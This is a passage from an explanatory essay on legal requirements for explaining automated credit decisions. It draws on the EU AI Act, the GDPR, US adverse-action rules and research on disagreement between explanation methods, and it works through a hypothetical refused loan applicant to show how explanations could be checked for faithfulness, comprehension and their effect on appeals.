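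The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts systems from the Act if they are already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If Ruth's bank keeps its present model, she may never have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

American law has a narrower rule for credit. Regulation B, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires a lender that refuses an application to either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness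 isn't obvious. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too short.

The commentary seems meant mainly to help the applicant understand the decision, since it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to be useful to her. The notice must also name the federal agency that supervises the lender, so she has somewhere to complain, but the notice rules don't entitle her to have the decision reconsidered.

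In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew two circulars on these notices, including one about complex algorithms, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation. According to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, the Bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the withdrawn guidance in its withdrawal notice.

### Why a law should not require agreement

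If an explanation is meant to let Ruth challenge the bank's decision, the bank has to mention the late payments so that she can dispute them. A bank that had to win her agreement would have a reason to leave them out.

Suppose a bank tries two letters on applicants it has refused a loan. The first lists every important factor, and 40% of the applicants who read it call the refusal justified, while 12% appeal. The second mentions only debts, which most people accept as a reason, and 55% call the refusal justified, while 4% appeal. Neither letter contains a false statement, but a bank judged by how many applicants call its refusals justified would send the second, and fewer mistakes would come to light because fewer applicants would appeal.

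A requirement to produce agreement would also penalise honesty about a bad system. If a bank's model marks people down for something they rightly consider irrelevant, a faithful explanation should make them approve of the model less. The bank could meet the requirement by hiding the flaw, which would probably be cheaper than fixing it.

Designers already discuss favouring acceptable explanations over true ones. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider a service robot whose behaviour surprises its user. They think it may be better to choose an explanation the user is "more likely to understand or accept over what is true", as long as it plausibly fits the robot's behaviour. That seems harmless if the robot only took a longer route around a building. For legal compliance, including with the GDPR, they insist on the true reason. But they warn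 that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the system's actual decision process or was constructed afterwards.

A respectable argument on the other side is that democratic governments ought to care whether people accept how officials make decisions about them, and that unjustified distrust can do real harm. If patients refused a system that matched kidneys better than doctors do, some of them would die waiting. In 2020, England's exam regulator pursued its technical goal faithfully, but the government still had to abandon the grades because families wouldn't accept them. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), tells businesses in a manual on Article 86 that high legal and ethical standards can strengthen consumers' trust in a company and in AI generally. The ministry also says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation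 or go to court, so it treats building trust and helping people challenge decisions as compatible.

Explaining a decision and winning acceptance for it often don't conflict. A good appeal process, for example, may well make people trust a bank more. The two aims conflict when someone judges an explanation by whether people accept the decision, because the organisation that writes the explanation can adjust the wording until approval rises. Governments can pursue acceptance in other ways, such as consulting people before building a system, publishing its results, letting outsiders inspect it or choosing a different goal for it.

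Rules could even require consent. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise the city to stop, and the city carried on. Letting such a council veto a model would make public acceptance matter a great deal and give the city a reason to listen, whereas requiring the city to raise the council's approval rating would encourage it to keep giving presentations.

### The parts of a usable requirement

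"AI decisions must be explainable" is too vague for anyone to comply with or enforce. A usable rule would specify who the explanation is for, which question it answers, how someone can check that it is faithful, how someone can check that people understand it, and what a person can do with it. The existing rules cover these points unevenly:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit notices |
|---|---|---|---|
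| Audience | The person concerned | The affected person | The applicant |
| Question answered | How her data led to the result | What role the AI played, and the main elements of the decision | What the principal reasons were |
| Faithfulness | Must describe what the organisation "actually applied" | Must be "clear and meaningful" | Must describe the factors actually scored |
| Comprehension | Must be intelligible, but no test | Must be clear, but no test | No test |
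| Challenge | Human intervention and a right to contest | Depends on rights in other laws | A supervising agency to contact |

The bank may need to explain the same refusal in three ways. Ruth needs a short letter in plain language. Her loan officer needs to know where the model tends to go wrong. A regulator needs the formula and other applicants' records, much as the Vienna expert proposed. One document for all three would probably be too technical for Ruth and not detailed enough for the regulator.

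The bank should also state in the letter what the explanation covers. For example, it could write that the table shows how the bank reached 68%, and that a public page shows how often the bank's estimates turn out right. Otherwise Ruth might take a detailed account of the calculation as proof that it is accurate.

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check for faithfulness. An inspector can enter Ruth's details, changing only her debts to €8,000, and see whether the model returns at least 75%. If it doesn't, the explanation is false. The inspector could repeat this for a random sample of letters without understanding how the model works. This check wouldn't reveal what the bank had left out, so a rule might require the bank to list every change that would have been enough by itself.

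To check comprehension, the bank could show the letter to people like its applicants and ask what would have changed the decision. It should also ask whether the letter proves that moving house makes people default, or that debts mattered more than anything else in the model. Readers who answer yes to either question have inferred too much from it. The most useful test might be to give readers a few facts about an applicant's life, including a month in hospital, and ask them to write an appeal.

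The appeal has to go to someone with the authority to change the decision, who will consider new information and answer by a deadline. Experiments suggest that being able to appeal makes a process seem fairer, but a regulator can check whether appeals actually work. If a bank rejected all of its last 5,000 appeals, it probably isn't reviewing them seriously, because its model is unlikely to have been right every time.

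### When several explanations are available

Even a bank trying to be honest has to choose between explanations. The CFPB allows lenders to select reasons in different ways and describes two of them. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or it can compare her with people who only just passed.

Suppose the bank treats the figures in Ruth's table as scores, and that people who only just passed averaged −5 for debts, −1 for late payments, −1 for time at their address, +1 for time in their job and +1 for having no earlier default. Added to the starting point of 80, these give 75, the cutoff. Ruth then compares with the two groups as follows:

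| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | −9 | −4 |
| Late payments | −6 | −5 |
| Time at address | −3 | −2 |
| Time in job | +4 | +3 |
| No earlier default | +2 | +1 |
| Total | −12 | −7 |

One method ranks debts first, and the other ranks late payments first. Both rankings are correct because the methods measure slightly different things. But Ruth can't do much in response to a letter that stresses her debts, whereas one that stresses late payments might prompt her to mention the hospital.

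With complex models, there is a wider choice of explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work, and 21 had often found that different methods disagreed about the same prediction. They counted it as disagreement when the methods gave different top factors, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. They didn't count differences in the numbers alone, since methods use different scales.

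The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several models. One of their measures is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of factors in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

If one method's top three factors for Ruth are debts, late payments and address, and another's are debts, address and job, their agreement is 2/3. This measure can overstate how much the methods agree. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven factors, so any two lists had to share at least three, for a minimum score of 0.6. Their rank correlation, which compares the order of all seven, is more informative. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, it was negative for some defendants, meaning that factors one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.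 The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because they had to rank 20 factors.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Some measure how the output would respond to a small change in an input, while SHAP divides the difference between the output and the average output among the inputs. A factor can matter a lot in one sense and little in the other, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any particular explanation is unfaithful. But because the methods disagree, a bank could run several respectable ones and send whichever result looks best.

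Professionals don't have a good way to choose between conflicting explanations either. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to practitioners and researchers, in 86% of responses the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

A regulator could limit a bank's freedom to choose how it explains decisions without deciding which method is best. It could require the bank to choose a method before seeing any applicant's results, use that method for everyone and record the choice. The bank could also run a second method on a sample of cases and report how often the main reason changes. If it changes in a third of cases, the bank shouldn't refer to "the main reason" in its letters to applicants.

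### Explaining why the system exists

Ruth would need a different kind of explanation to learn why the bank set its cutoff at 75%. Yurrita calls this kind *process-centric* because it tells affected people why an organisation made the choices it did in building and using its system.

Existing documents, such as the data sheets and model cards that some developers publish, mostly describe a system for the people who build or use it. They might state that the bank trained its model on ten years of its own loans. A process-centric explanation would add why the bank used those loans, who was missing from them and what harm that could do. For example, a bank that had rarely lent to people on short leases would have little evidence about whether they repay. That information would be much more useful to Ben than a list of Ruth's inputs.

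An organisation can explain the reasons for its design choices only if it had reasons. Yurrita points out that data scientists often make such choices without noticing, for instance when they remove unusual records from the data. Different departments also negotiate over what the model should predict. The organisation would need to record its reasons when it makes each choice, and give staff the training and time to do so. Reasons that a bank reconstructed years later for a complaint could be as unreliable as any other after-the-fact explanation. Yurrita proposes process-centric explanations but does not test them, and nobody has yet shown that they help people contest decisions.

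An ordinary appeal probably isn't the right place for objections to the cutoff. The employee who reviews Ruth's case can take account of her month in hospital but can't lower the cutoff for everybody. Those objections need to reach someone who can change it, such as the bank's board, a regulator or an elected council. Otherwise, the bank would be explaining its policy to people who can't affect it.

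### Testing an explanation on opposed groups

Organisations that test an explanation at all are likely to ask whether people approve of the decision more after reading it. An average can hide what happened. Suppose the bank recruits equal numbers of people who trust automated lending and people who distrust it, having asked for their views some weeks earlier. All of them read about a refusal like Ruth's, and a random half of each group also read the explanation. They then say whether they approve of the decision:

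| | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust automated lending | 60% | 66% |
| People who distrust it | 40% | 34% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 20 points | 32 points |

The explanation raised approval by six points in one group and lowered it by six in the other, so the gap between them grew by 12 points while the average stayed the same. A bank that looked only at the average might conclude that the letter had no effect.

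The wider gap alone doesn't show whether the explanation failed. To judge that, the bank would need to know what people understood. If those who distrust automated lending misread the letter, the bank should rewrite it. If both groups understood it equally well but disagreed about whether a lender should count a recent move, rewriting the letter won't settle the disagreement. If the distrustful group noticed that length of stay stands in for ethnicity, the explanation worked, and the bank should fix the model.

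The test should therefore include separate questions about how the output arose, whether people think it is accurate and whether they think it is justified. People should also rate how sure they are of each answer. Among real applicants, the bank could count how many appeal, how many give a specific reason and how many succeed.

Sample size limits how much the bank can conclude. With 100 people in each of the four cells, the standard error of the change in the gap is

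$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.34 \times 0.66}{100}} \approx 0.096$$

or 9.6 points. The 95% interval is about 12 ± 19, so the true change could be anything from a narrowing of 7 points to a widening of 31. The unchanged average isn't certain either, because the true average could have risen or fallen by about 9 points. A study of 400 people therefore couldn't establish that this explanation drives people apart, or that it doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point change, the bank would need about 2,000 people.

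Testing comprehension usually takes fewer people than testing for polarisation. If 85 of the 100 trusting readers understood the letter and only 70 of the 100 distrustful ones did, the difference would be 15 points, give or take 11, which is enough to show that the distrustful readers understood it less well. A small bank could therefore reasonably test comprehension even if it couldn't afford to test for polarisation.

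A larger organisation could run the whole test twice, once with a sound model and once with a deliberately flawed one, as researchers have done with models biased against women. Changes in approval would then be informative, because a good explanation should make people more willing to accept the sound model's decisions and less willing to accept the flawed model's. If the explanation raised approval of both, it would be persuading people without helping them judge the decisions.
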